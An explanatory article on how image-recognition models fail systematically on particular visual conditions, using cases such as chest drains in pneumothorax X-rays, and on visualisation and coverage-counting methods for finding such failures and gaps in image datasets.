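# Finding systematic recognition failures and coverage gaps in image datasets

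## What a systematic recognition failure is

A systematic recognition failure is an error that an image-recognition model makes repeatedly on pictures that share a visual condition, meaning a describable way an image can look. Examples include night scenes, snow, and objects half hidden behind other objects. A model can label nearly every picture in a standard test correctly and still get most pictures with one such condition wrong, often because the condition was rare or absent in the images it learned from. Researchers who look for these failures therefore examine both what a model gets wrong and what an image collection lacks.

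### Training, testing and the average

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. A detector also marks where each object is in the picture. Developers build a classifier by feeding correctly labeled images to a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the network's adjustable numbers to lower the loss.

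A network can memorise its training images, so success on them is weak evidence that it can recognise new ones. Developers therefore keep some labelled images out of training as a test set. They compare the network's answers on these images with the labels and compute accuracy, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) defines as the number of correct predictions divided by the number of examples. The training and test sets usually come from a random split of one collection, so both contain the same conditions in about the same proportions. Accuracy therefore depends on the mixture of images in the test set as well as on the network. Consistent with this, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracies do not carry over from one dataset to another, even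 when the two are similar.

Suppose a classifier scores 95% on 10,000 test images but gets only 40% right on the 200 that are night scenes. Then 120 of its 500 errors are at night, so 2% of the images produce 24% of the errors. The other 380 errors fall among 9,800 daytime images, so daytime accuracy is 96.1%, and an error is about fifteen times as likely at night as by day. The 95% average doesn't reveal this failure, because a group that makes up a share *p* of the test images can never move the average by more than *p*. Here, the average would range only from 94.2% if the classifier got every night image wrong to 96.2% if it got them all right.

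The obvious remedy is to score night scenes separately, but this requires somebody to suspect that night matters and to have a record of which images are night scenes. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for a similar approach in its field, with the relevant subsets marked in the test set and each one scored separately.

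### The collapsed lungs and the chest drains

The best-known medical case involves ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The labels recorded whether a patient had a collapsed lung but omitted an important detail, whether a chest drain was present.

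*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a ready-made network that reproduced a well-known detector for this collection. "Hidden stratification" means that a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) without a drain were very common among the cases it had missed. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist and the study's lead author, then labelled each pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was present, and the team scored the two groups separately.

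| Measure | All collapsed lungs | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity at 50% specificity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | – | 0.90 | 0.60 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The sensitivity row gives the share of collapsed lungs that the network detects when its threshold is low enough to flag half of the patients without the disease. Even at that threshold, it missed 15% of the collapsed lungs without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

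In this test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The overall AUC of 0.87 therefore mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, and who were at almost no further risk. The network did worst on untreated patients. These patients could die without treatment, so they are the ones a detector would help. A regulator who saw only the overall AUC could not have known about this failure.

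The gap alone does not prove that the network was relying on the drains. Small untreated pneumothoraces are faint and radiologists often miss them too, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues allow may have widened the difference. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Slicing Through Bias*. They trained their own networks on ChestX-ray14 and on a second collection, CheXpert. These networks assigned a higher probability to pneumothorax when the image showed a drain, even among patients who did not have a pneumothorax. The faintness of the disease cannot easily explain that. The drains also accounted for much of a puzzling difference in performance between male and female patients. On CheXpert, this difference was statistically significant with the natural distribution of drains, but not after the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes.

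The 80% figure is less certain than the gap. Olesen and colleagues used annotations that came partly from non-experts, and by those annotations only about 43% of women and 50% of men with pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14 had a drain.

### Slices, error slices and embeddings

A slice is a subset of images that share a visual condition or some other attribute. An error slice is a slice on which a model does clearly worse than on the rest of its data; some papers call it a blindspot. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a formal version. A model has degraded performance on a slice if

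E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1 ] < E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0 ] − ε

Here X is an image, Y its true label and h(X) the model's answer. The function ℓ scores the answer. If it gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the expected value E is accuracy. S is 1 for images inside the slice and 0 for those outside. The margin ε depends on the application; Eyuboglu and colleagues set it at ten percentage points in their experiments. The night scenes above qualify under that margin, since 40 is far below 96.1 − 10 = 86.1.

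The inequality alone is too permissive, because the set of all a model's mistakes satisfies it with an accuracy of zero but is uninformative. Researchers therefore also require coherence, meaning that the images in a slice should fit one description that a person would recognise. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows how omitting this requirement can mislead. If a model correctly classifies 90% of images of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as though the model always fails on such images.

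The description of an error slice should also include the true label. In the chest case, "X-rays without a drain" is a poor description, because a network that looks for drains will do well on healthy lungs without one. Its errors are concentrated in collapsed lungs without a drain, which it misses, and healthy lungs with a drain, which it wrongly flags as collapsed. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) includes the true label in its definition by comparing images with and without an attribute only within the same class.

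A radiologist had to identify the drains by eye, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automated method. Just before its final decision, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images get nearby embeddings. The team took the embeddings of all test images with the pneumothorax label and ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups by closeness. They then compared a group with many errors and a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, although the algorithm used no drain labels. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure separated almost nothing. An algorithm that proposes error slices like this, without being given their definitions beforehand, is called a slice discovery method. Domino is a later example.

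Many later methods take their embeddings from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so their similarity can be measured directly. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six medical models of this type as classifiers. It measured each X-ray's similarity to a phrase naming the disease and to the phrase "Chest No Findings", then turned the two values into a probability. Five of the six models did better on X-rays with drains, so training on paired text had not removed the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and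 0.812 without. However, its drain labels were unreliable. Three of the five images inspected by eye had a visible drain but were labeled "no drain".

### Three causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures and sorted them by cause: rare conditions, misleading correlations and wrong labels.

A rare condition contributes little to the loss, so a network can reach a low loss without learning to recognize it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. They trained a network to predict only the broad classes. When they removed 75% of the dolphins from the training images, accuracy fell from 78% to 64% on dolphins, but only from 69% to 65% on marine mammals as a whole.

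Dermatology has a misleading correlation like the one with chest drains. Dermatologists mark suspicious moles with violet ink, so photographs of melanoma often contain ink. Networks trained on these photographs learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer and do worse on unmarked moles.

The bone and joint X-rays also had wrong labels. Only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were labeled abnormal, and a network trained on these labels reached an AUC of 0.76 on that disease, compared with 0.91 overall. The disease is also hard to see, so wrong labels may not explain the whole gap. The CIFAR-100 experiments better isolate the effect of wrong labels. After the researchers gave a quarter of the mountain images a random wrong label, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%.

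Among the causes of systematic failure, only rarity is a coverage gap, which means that a dataset has too few examples of a condition, judged against a stated threshold. The threshold is a choice, and 200 night images would meet a threshold of 100 but not one of 500. More images will not correct wrong labels, and more X-rays from the same hospitals would include more drains. The distinction is not always clear, since a collapsed lung without a drain can itself be a rare combination of common things. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a slice discovery method, separates rare combinations of correctly recognised features from other types of failure.

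### Missing from training, missing from the test, or present and still failing

When a condition is missing from the training set but well represented in the test set, scoring that condition separately reveals any failure. There may be none, because networks sometimes recognise things under conditions that their training images did not show. How well a network does this is its generalisation ability. Experiments that deliberately leave conditions out of training can distinguish this property of the trained network from the coverage gap in the data.

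A recognition failure is harder to detect when the test set lacks the condition that causes it. Removing the 200 night scenes from the earlier example raises measured accuracy from 95% to 96.1%, though the model is just as bad at night. Having only a handful of images is not much better. If the model gets four out of ten night scenes right, its true night accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Sourget and colleagues found erratic results for Asian patients and patients aged 18 to 25, probably because the test set had so few positive cases from these groups. Slice discovery cannot find missing conditions because it can only group the images it has. *FailureAtlas* (2025), a paper on image generators, lists this dependence on a fixed evaluation set among the weaknesses of existing methods. Because training and test sets so often come from the same collection, a condition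 missing from the training set is usually missing from the test set too.

Finally, a model can fail on a condition even when the dataset has a reasonable number of examples of it. Every subclass in CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, yet Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found subclasses on which accuracy was more than 30 points below that of the broad class. To check that this was not chance, they shuffled the subclass labels within each class, and the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average.

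The chest drains belong here too, and two later results suggest repairs other than collecting more X-rays, though both required someone to name the drain first. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial detector whose training labels covered 124 findings, including drains. Its performance did not drop meaningfully on patients without drains. However, most of the paper's authors worked for the vendor, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician warned a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, that drains might mislead a pneumothorax detector. The agent trained a separate drain detector, used it to label ChestX-ray14, and rebalanced the training images across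 drain and disease. It also trained the pneumothorax detector to discard information about drains. Dependence on drains, measured by partial correlation, fell from 0.53 to 0.07, and AUC on drain-free images rose in all five test cohorts, in one of them from 0.701 to 0.898.

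## Inspecting a dataset with pictures and maps

Researchers have to notice that some X-rays show chest drains before they can score those images separately. The most direct way to notice such a condition is to look at the images, but viewing all of ChestX-ray14 at one image per second would take 31 hours. Researchers have therefore developed ways to condense a collection into a few pictures, or to arrange it on a screen so that a person can see many images at once.

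### Averages and principal components

The simplest summary is an average image. A program resizes all the images of a class to the same dimensions and takes the mean colour at each pixel position. Features that appear in the same place across the images stay visible, while the rest blurs into grey. Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, note that class averages can expose shortcuts, which are cues that a classifier might use instead of the object. Averaging works best on images that are alike. For the cars in PASCAL VOC 2006, an older benchmark, the survey shows a separate average for each pose, since mixing front and side views would blur both.

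The same method works on object masks, which mark the pixels each object covers. Adding up the masks of all the computer mice in MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, shows that mice sit mostly in the lower part of the picture. Developers often flip training images left to right to add variety, but this still leaves few mice at the top. A gap like this can affect a model. Alsallakh and colleagues describe a traffic-light detector that was tested by placing a traffic light at various positions in a blank image. The detector's score was higher where lights had been common in the training set.

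Principal component analysis measures variation instead of averaging it away. It treats each image as a long list of pixel values and finds the direction along which these lists differ most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In symbols, if x̄ is the average image, the components are the eigenvectors of

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

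and each eigenvalue, divided by the sum of them all, gives the share of the variance that its component explains. A component has one number per pixel and colour, so it can itself be displayed as a picture.

Alsallakh and colleagues applied this to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, after cropping each image to its object and shrinking it to 40 by 40 pixels. The first component separates dark images from bright ones and explains about 24% of the variance. The fourth runs from orange to sky blue (3.3%), and the twelfth from violet to green (1.24%). The team therefore predicted that removing the blue channel would reduce a classifier's accuracy more than removing the green one. When they replaced one channel at a time with the mean of the other two, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard classifier, fell from 69.7% to 60.6% without blue and to 62.1% without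 green, so the prediction was correct by a small margin. Removing red lowered accuracy the most, to 56.5%.

Pixel components mainly describe light and colour across the frame. A close-up of a black dog and a street at night both fall at the dark end of the first component, and no single component captures whether an object is half hidden. Researchers mostly use embeddings to find conditions that a person would name.

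### Maps of embeddings

An embedding has hundreds of numbers, and a screen has two dimensions. The best-known way to flatten one onto the other is t-SNE. For each image *i*, it turns the distances d to all other images into weights that sum to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all images except *i*. The algorithm chooses the width σᵢ separately for each image so that every image has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It averages the weights in the two directions, computes a similar set of weights q from the positions on the map, and moves the points to reduce the mismatch Σ p log(p/q). Pairs with a large p dominate this sum, so t-SNE prioritises keeping close neighbours together.

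When embeddings form compact and well-separated groups, earlier theorems guarantee that t-SNE will draw separate groups. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that the reverse doesn't hold. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator above by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the map stays exactly the same. The order of each image's neighbours also stays the same, but with a large enough C, all the images are almost equally far apart and there are hardly any clusters left. A viewer therefore can't tell from clearly separated groups on a map how distinct those groups are in the embeddings.

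The paper's second result matters more for finding rare conditions. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point extremely far from all the others, whatever the data. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. This may be because the weights in the formula sum to 1 even for an isolated image, so its total weight on neighbours is as large as any other image's. A dataset's only snow scene could therefore appear among the other images and go unnoticed.

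People also misread these maps. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret the gaps between clusters as real distances, which neither t-SNE nor the related method UMAP reliably preserves.

Even so, maps can reveal real failures. In an appendix, Plumb and colleagues checked whether failures reported in earlier papers were visible on a map. They took a classifier's embeddings of all the training images of one class, reduced them to two dimensions with scvis, a method related to t-SNE, and coloured each point by the classifier's confidence in the correct label. A failure should then appear as a patch of pale, low-confidence points, and eight of the nine known failures did.

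Some maps also corrected earlier explanations of failures. On one map, an ImageNet classifier did about as well on tench (a freshwater fish) in nets as on tench in hands, and its low confidence was concentrated in tench underwater. A previous study had found that the classifier relied on anglers' hands to recognise tench, which suggests that it should fail on any tench without a person. Plumb and colleagues then collected 120 new images from Google Images, 40 each of tench with people, in nets and underwater. The classifier got 40, 39 and 35 right, respectively, which is consistent with the map, but the difference is only a few images.

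The failures were irregularly distributed. Ties without people were spread over several groups, with cats wearing ties in a group of their own. Black-and-white photographs of baseball teams formed one tiny cluster, while frisbees without dogs or people looked more like outliers. For baseball gloves away from a baseball field, confidence changed gradually between these images and their neighbours, nearly all of which were on a field, so the group had no clear border. Plumb and colleagues expect algorithms that split the data with straight cuts to fail on small clusters, and those that model clusters as rounded blobs to fail on outliers.

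A person may be better than a clustering algorithm at telling failures apart. In experiments with synthetic images, the team trained models with planted failures, which experimenters build in deliberately so that they know what a method should find. The team inspected ten cases in which PlaneSpot, its own algorithm for clustering such maps, had grouped several planted failures together. In eight of the ten, the failures were easy to tell apart by eye.

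However, the inspectors knew which failures to look for, except in one class, "library", which had no reported failures. There they found low confidence on the outsides of libraries and on single bookshelves. The low confidence on bookshelves may be a labelling problem, since ImageNet has a separate class for bookcases. One known failure, on tiger cats whose faces were not in close-up, did not show up. A condition may not show up because the network gives images with and without it nearly the same embedding, in which case no layout can separate them, or because the flattening discards the difference.

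### Zooming and searching

A map of 100,000 thumbnails is unreadable because the pictures overlap. *AEye* (Grötschla, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2024) solves this with layers, as online street maps do. It embeds each image with CLIP, places it with UMAP and divides the map into square tiles whose sides halve at every zoom level. In each tile, k-means picks a fixed number of representative images, and those already on screen stay in place as the user zooms in. When the user types a phrase, AEye embeds it with CLIP and jumps to the image with the most similar embedding.

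The map separates the handwritten digits in MNIST from one another, and it separates men from women in the celebrity portraits of CelebA-HQ. Both results are unsurprising. In the paper's more ambitious example, a developer discovers under-represented categories and labelling errors in MS COCO, but the scenario is hypothetical and the paper reports no user study.

Text search makes coverage gaps easy to miss because it always returns something. If a dataset has no snow, a search for "snow" returns whatever images CLIP places nearest, perhaps of a white beach, and the user has to notice that they are wrong. This is even harder when a search combines conditions, such as a crossroads with traffic lights at dusk. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbeScout* that one visually dominant condition can raise the overall similarity score and hide the absence of another.

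ProbeScout therefore scores each condition separately. For each condition, a vision-language model judges whether a small sample of images meets it, and the system trains small classifiers on the answers. It multiplies the classifiers' scores, so an image ranks high only if every condition holds, and it also shows each score, so the user can see which condition a near miss fails. In a comparison on ten search tasks, ProbeScout ranked images better than the vision-language model did when asked about every image, even though ProbeScout used the model's labels for at most 2% of them. The evaluation measured how well the system finds images that exist. Another recent tool, *Reveal* (2026), lets users explore city images and saves each search and filter as a step in a diagram, recording what they have already looked for.

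### Treemaps

*DendroMap* (Bertucci, Hamid and colleagues, 2022) replaces the two-dimensional map with a tree of clusters. It starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until one holds everything, using a rule (Ward linkage) that favours compact and balanced groups. The program draws the resulting tree as nested rectangles filled with thumbnails. Each rectangle's area is roughly proportional to its number of images, and the model's accuracy appears above it. Clicking on a rectangle enlarges it and reveals the groups inside. If a cluster has 150 images and there is room for 30, the program shows every fifth.

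In a worked example on CIFAR-100, the least accurate of the eight initial clusters, at 57%, consisted mostly of human faces. Zooming in showed one group in which the model mixed up "woman" and "girl", and another in which it mixed up "man" and "boy". The model could apparently tell the sexes apart but not children from adults, which its overall accuracy would not have revealed.

The proportional layout makes rare conditions easy to miss, because a condition found in 2% of the images gets about 2% of the screen. A tree also puts each image in only one place, so a snowy night scene has to be grouped with either the snow scenes or the night scenes. *Interactive Hypergraph Visual Analytics for Exploring Large and Complex Image Collections* (2025) proposes a structure that lets an image belong to several groups.

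Bertucci and colleagues compared DendroMap, a treemap, with t-SNE-Grid, which moves the images of a t-SNE map onto a regular grid. Twenty students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning did seven tasks with each tool, on different images and in a balanced order. Speed did not differ significantly on any task. When students sorted 40 classes into four groups, their groups covered 82% of the classes with DendroMap and 73% with the grid (p = 0.089, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time), but the DendroMap groups overlapped more. When asked to find a wrongly labelled image, 15 students made a reasonable choice with DendroMap and 12 with the grid.

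The students clearly preferred DendroMap to the grid. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.05 against 5.15 for detailed analysis and 6.65 against 5.80 for wanting to use it again. The study is therefore good evidence that they preferred DendroMap, but weak evidence that they performed better with it. They also never had to find a failing group or a missing condition, and the one task about a model's accuracy on groups was to find groups with *high* accuracy. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review, calls user studies of embedding maps relatively rare and asks for larger ones with specific goals.

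### Noticing what is absent

A map shows only the images a dataset contains, so viewers need outside knowledge to notice what is missing. Bertucci and colleagues illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, with an imaginary data scientist in Southeast Asia who browses the taxis in ImageNet. She sees that most are black or yellow and makes a note to add multicoloured ones, because she knows that taxis in her country look like that.

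A second collection can supply some of that knowledge. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested interfaces that put training and test images side by side. They built a training set of 5,000 celebrity faces and a test set of 10,000, of which 1,000 had attributes missing from training. The missing attributes were glasses, smiles and neckties in one task, and hats and facial hair in the other. The 60 participants had to work out how the two sets differed.

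The study varied two things. One was how people chose where to look. In the nearest-neighbour version, they picked a suspicious test image and saw similar training images on the left and similar test images on the right. In the cluster version, they picked a ready-made group of test images and saw it beside the closest training images. The other was the embedding that decided which images counted as similar. It came either from an ordinary ImageNet classifier or from a network trained to estimate the density ratio

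r(x) = p_train(x) / p_test(x)

which is low for images that are rarer in training than in the test set. Each participant used one embedding and both ways of looking, which gave 15 people per combination and task. The table shows how many of the 15 found each difference.

| Embedding and way of looking | Glasses | Smiles | Neckties | Hats | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 4 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
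| ImageNet, clusters | 4 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Density ratio, nearest neighbours | 7 | 13 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Density ratio, clusters | 11 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

The density-ratio embedding with nearest neighbours did best overall. In the first task, 85% of the differences that people reported with it were real, compared with 35% to 48% for the other combinations. Glasses were an exception, since more people found them with clusters, though that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.132). The groups are small, and only six of the study's 30 statistical comparisons fell below p = 0.05, though that is more than the one or two expected by chance alone.

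The suspicion scores were the same for both embeddings, so it was the change in which images counted as similar that raised the number of people who noticed smiles from 6 to 13. This shows how much a viewer depends on what the embedding encodes. Even with the best combination, only 4 of 15 people noticed the neckties. The approach also needs a second collection that contains the condition missing from the training collection, so a test set split off from the training collection will seldom work.

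### How developers look for failures

Few developers seem to work this way. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners from industry and public organisations for about an hour each. They described a model that recognises rooms for blind users and asked each practitioner how they would decide whether to release it. As a deliberate trap, the scenario's training photographs came from the web and showed elegant, professionally lit rooms, whereas the users would be taking snapshots at home.

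Participants typically started with the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each class for each other class. The most experienced then tried different architectures and training settings before examining the content of the images, which one called "the last step." Less experienced participants turned to the data sooner, but some assumed that better data would fix everything. Only two of the seven most experienced participants worried about natural changes in the images, such as darker rooms. Among those with moderate or high experience, 75% did not discuss searching for failures they had not yet seen until the interviewer raised the subject.

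After guessing that a model relied on some object, most of them said they would change the data or the model, retrain, and see whether accuracy improved. Only three proposed checking the guess directly, for example by hiding part of an image. These answers concern a hypothetical case, so actual practice may be better or worse.

Participants wanted to group images with similar content, search for images containing particular things, and get summaries of which objects appear in a class. Tools for some of this already existed. DendroMap had come out the year before, and *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023), presented at the same conference, describes a system for comparing misclassified images and checking whether a pattern such as black fur is missing from a class or misleadingly tied to another. But Balayn and colleagues found that their participants hardly used research tools, mostly because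 they had never heard of them.

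## Counting which conditions a dataset lacks

Someone browsing a map of images has to notice for themselves that a condition is missing. If a dataset comes with a table of the conditions in each image, a program can find the gaps by counting. Counting one condition at a time is easy, but it misses combinations. For example, a training set can have plenty of night scenes and rainy scenes but almost no scenes of rain at night.

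### Patterns and thresholds

In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) developed a method to search for such combinations. They designed it for tables of any kind and tested it on data about criminal records, Airbnb listings and diamonds, not on images.

Their basic unit is the pattern. For each attribute in the table, a pattern gives either a value or a wildcard, written X, which matches anything. If the attributes are time, weather and place, the pattern (night, X, city) matches every night scene in a city, whatever the weather. The coverage of a pattern P in a dataset D is the number of items *t* that match it:

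cov(P) = |{ t ∈ D : for every attribute i, P[i] = X or P[i] = t[i] }|

A pattern is covered if at least τ items in the dataset match it, and uncovered otherwise. Asudeh and colleagues let the user choose the threshold τ, but mention a statistical rule of thumb of about 30 and a recommendation from survey research of 20 to 50 people per minor subgroup. Those figures are for estimating something about a group. They were not worked out for neural networks, which may need far more or far fewer images.

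One gap usually produces many uncovered patterns, because if rain at night is rare, then rain at night in the city is at least as rare. Asudeh and colleagues therefore report only the maximal uncovered patterns, which are the uncovered patterns that become covered if you replace any one of their values with a wildcard.

Suppose a training set has 757 street photographs, distributed like this:

| | City | Country |
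|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 400 | 200 |
| Day, rain | 60 | 30 |
| Night, dry | 50 | 12 |
| Night, rain | 3 | 2 |

With a threshold of 10, three patterns are uncovered: (night, rain, city) with 3 images, (night, rain, country) with 2, and (night, rain, X) with 5. The first two are not maximal, because replacing the place with a wildcard gives (night, rain, X), which is also uncovered. That pattern is maximal because the dataset has 67 night scenes and 95 rainy ones, both above the threshold. The report to the developer therefore has one line, "rain at night, in any place".

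The number of maximal uncovered patterns depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 15 images, night in the country (14 images) becomes a second, and at 50, rain in the country (32 images) becomes a third.

### Searching the combinations

If attribute *i* has cᵢ possible values, there are (c₁ + 1)(c₂ + 1)… patterns, where the extra 1 is for the wildcard. The street photographs have only 27 patterns, but a dataset with 17 yes-or-no attributes has about 129 million. Asudeh and colleagues avoid counting them all by relying on the fact that adding a condition to a pattern can never increase its count. Any pattern more specific than an uncovered one is therefore also uncovered, and any pattern more general than a covered one is also covered.

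Of the paper's three search methods, the top-down search starts with (X, X, X), where X matches any value, and adds one condition at a time. When it finds only 5 images for (night, rain, X), it skips the two more specific patterns below, since neither can have more than 5. The bottom-up search starts with the eight full combinations and finds two with fewer than the required 10 images. It adds their counts to get 5 for rain at night, then stops because night alone and rain alone each include a combination already found to have enough images.

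The top-down search is slow when most patterns are covered, and the bottom-up search is slow when most are not. The third algorithm, DeepDiver, goes straight down until it hits an uncovered pattern, then climbs as long as it finds a more general pattern that is also uncovered. It stops at a maximal uncovered pattern and then needs no more counts for any pattern above or below it.

All three algorithms took under two minutes on a million Airbnb listings with up to 17 attributes. No algorithm can be fast on every dataset, since the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. However, most of these patterns are very specific. A sample of 1,000 listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50 had several thousand, but only one involved a single attribute and fewer than forty involved two. A developer who cares only about single conditions and pairs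 can stop the search there. With this limit, DeepDiver handled 35 attributes in about ten seconds.

### Choosing what to collect

One new image can help fill several gaps. Suppose the developer of the street dataset sets the threshold at 50 images and wants to cover every pair of conditions. Rain at night is 45 images short, night in the country is 36 short, and rain in the country is 18 short. Filling each gap separately would take 99 new images, but 45 photographs of rainy nights in the country would fill all three.

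Finding the smallest such collection is a hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy approximation. It picks the full combination that matches the most uncovered patterns, crosses those patterns off, and repeats until none is left. The developer still has to collect enough images of each chosen combination to reach the threshold.

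Some combinations of values, such as a pregnant man, do not exist, so an expert first writes rules to exclude them. The researchers tried this on COMPAS, a set of 6,889 criminal records, using sex, age group, race and marital status. With a threshold of 10 records, each individual value was covered, but 65 maximal patterns were uncovered, 19 of them pairs of values. One of these pairs was widowed and Hispanic, which matched only two people. After the researchers excluded unknown marital status and people under 20 who were not single, the algorithm proposed collecting five kinds of record to cover the remaining pairs.

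### Counting images that have no labels

Most image collections have no table of conditions. A classifier could fill one in, and researchers also use automatic labels to analyse a model's errors, but wrong labels can hide the gap that the count is meant to find. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2023) tested the face-analysis software DeepFace on 3,000 faces, 20 of them women. In one configuration, DeepFace labelled sex correctly for 96.5% of the faces, but only 8% of the faces it labelled as women were women. Those two figures imply that it labelled about 100 faces as women, so a count that required at least 50 women would have found no gap.

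Asking people to label every image is more reliable but expensive. Mousavi and colleagues instead show workers a group of images and ask whether it contains at least one example of the condition. The algorithm discards the group if the answer is no, and otherwise splits it in half and asks again. Each separate group with a "yes" contains at least one example, so the number of these groups is a lower bound on the number of examples. The algorithm stops once this bound reaches the threshold.

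In the paper's worked example there are 16 images and the threshold is 3:

1. The answer for all 16 is yes, so there is at least one example.
2. The answers for both halves are yes, so there are at least two.
3. The algorithm asks about the first four images in each half. Both answers are no, so the other four in each half must contain an example, and it doesn't need to ask.
4. It splits one of those remaining fours into two pairs and gets two more yeses. There are now at least three examples, and it stops after seven questions.

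For N images shown in groups of at most *n*, the number of questions grows at worst in proportion to N/n + τ log n. The first term comes from showing every image once, and the second comes from narrowing down to individual examples.

The team ran a live test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with 1,522 faces, a threshold of 50 and groups of up to 50 faces. Checking whether women were covered took 71 to 75 tasks, depending on how the team screened workers, compared with 284 to 386 when workers saw one face at a time. Workers got 1.36% of individual answers wrong, and majority voting corrected those errors.

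The saving is in the number of tasks, and the researchers priced every task equally. The saving in labour is smaller, because looking through 50 faces takes longer than looking at one. This was also the easier case, because the set had 215 women and the search could stop after finding 50. To confirm a gap, workers have to see every image at least once. In simulations the number of questions never exceeded 6% of the number of images, but the 3,000 faces with 20 women needed 221 questions, or 7.4%.

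A good classifier can further reduce the number of questions. The algorithm has workers check the images the classifier labelled as women for mistakes. On a set of 994 faces where DeepFace's "woman" labels were almost all correct, this took 14 or 17 questions, compared with 80 without the classifier. But on 3,000 faces with 200 women, where nearly half of DeepFace's "woman" labels were wrong, it took 89 or 97 questions instead of 51.

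### Coverage among embeddings

Both methods require someone to name the conditions first. Embeddings can reveal sparse areas without names. *Coverage*, a documentation page for DataEval, a Python library that checks datasets, describes one such measure. For each image, the library finds the radius of the smallest ball around its embedding that contains *k* images, where *k* is 30 by default. A large radius means that the image has few similar neighbours. The library flags an image as uncovered if its radius exceeds a fixed cutoff or, under the adaptive cutoff, if its radius is among the largest *x* per cent in the dataset.

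*k* works somewhat like the threshold τ. If a dataset has ten snow scenes that are close together and far from everything else, a ball around any of them must include other kinds of image to contain 30, so all ten get a large radius. The program measures distances between the embeddings themselves, so it can also find a lone snow scene that t-SNE might draw inside an ordinary cluster. But thirty or more near-copies of one snow photograph would count as well covered.

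Neither cutoff is satisfactory. A fixed radius has no natural value, because distances depend on the embedding, and DataEval's documentation calls the choice arbitrary. The adaptive cutoff flags the same share of images whether or not anything is wrong. DataEval's *How to detect undersampled data subsets* applies it to 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with *k* = 20 and a cutoff of 1%. The cutoff flags 20 digits, as it would for any 2,000 images. Some are oddly shaped 2s and 7s, which may be under-represented styles, while others may be isolated outliers. The program does not identify what the flagged images have in common, so a person has to work that out.

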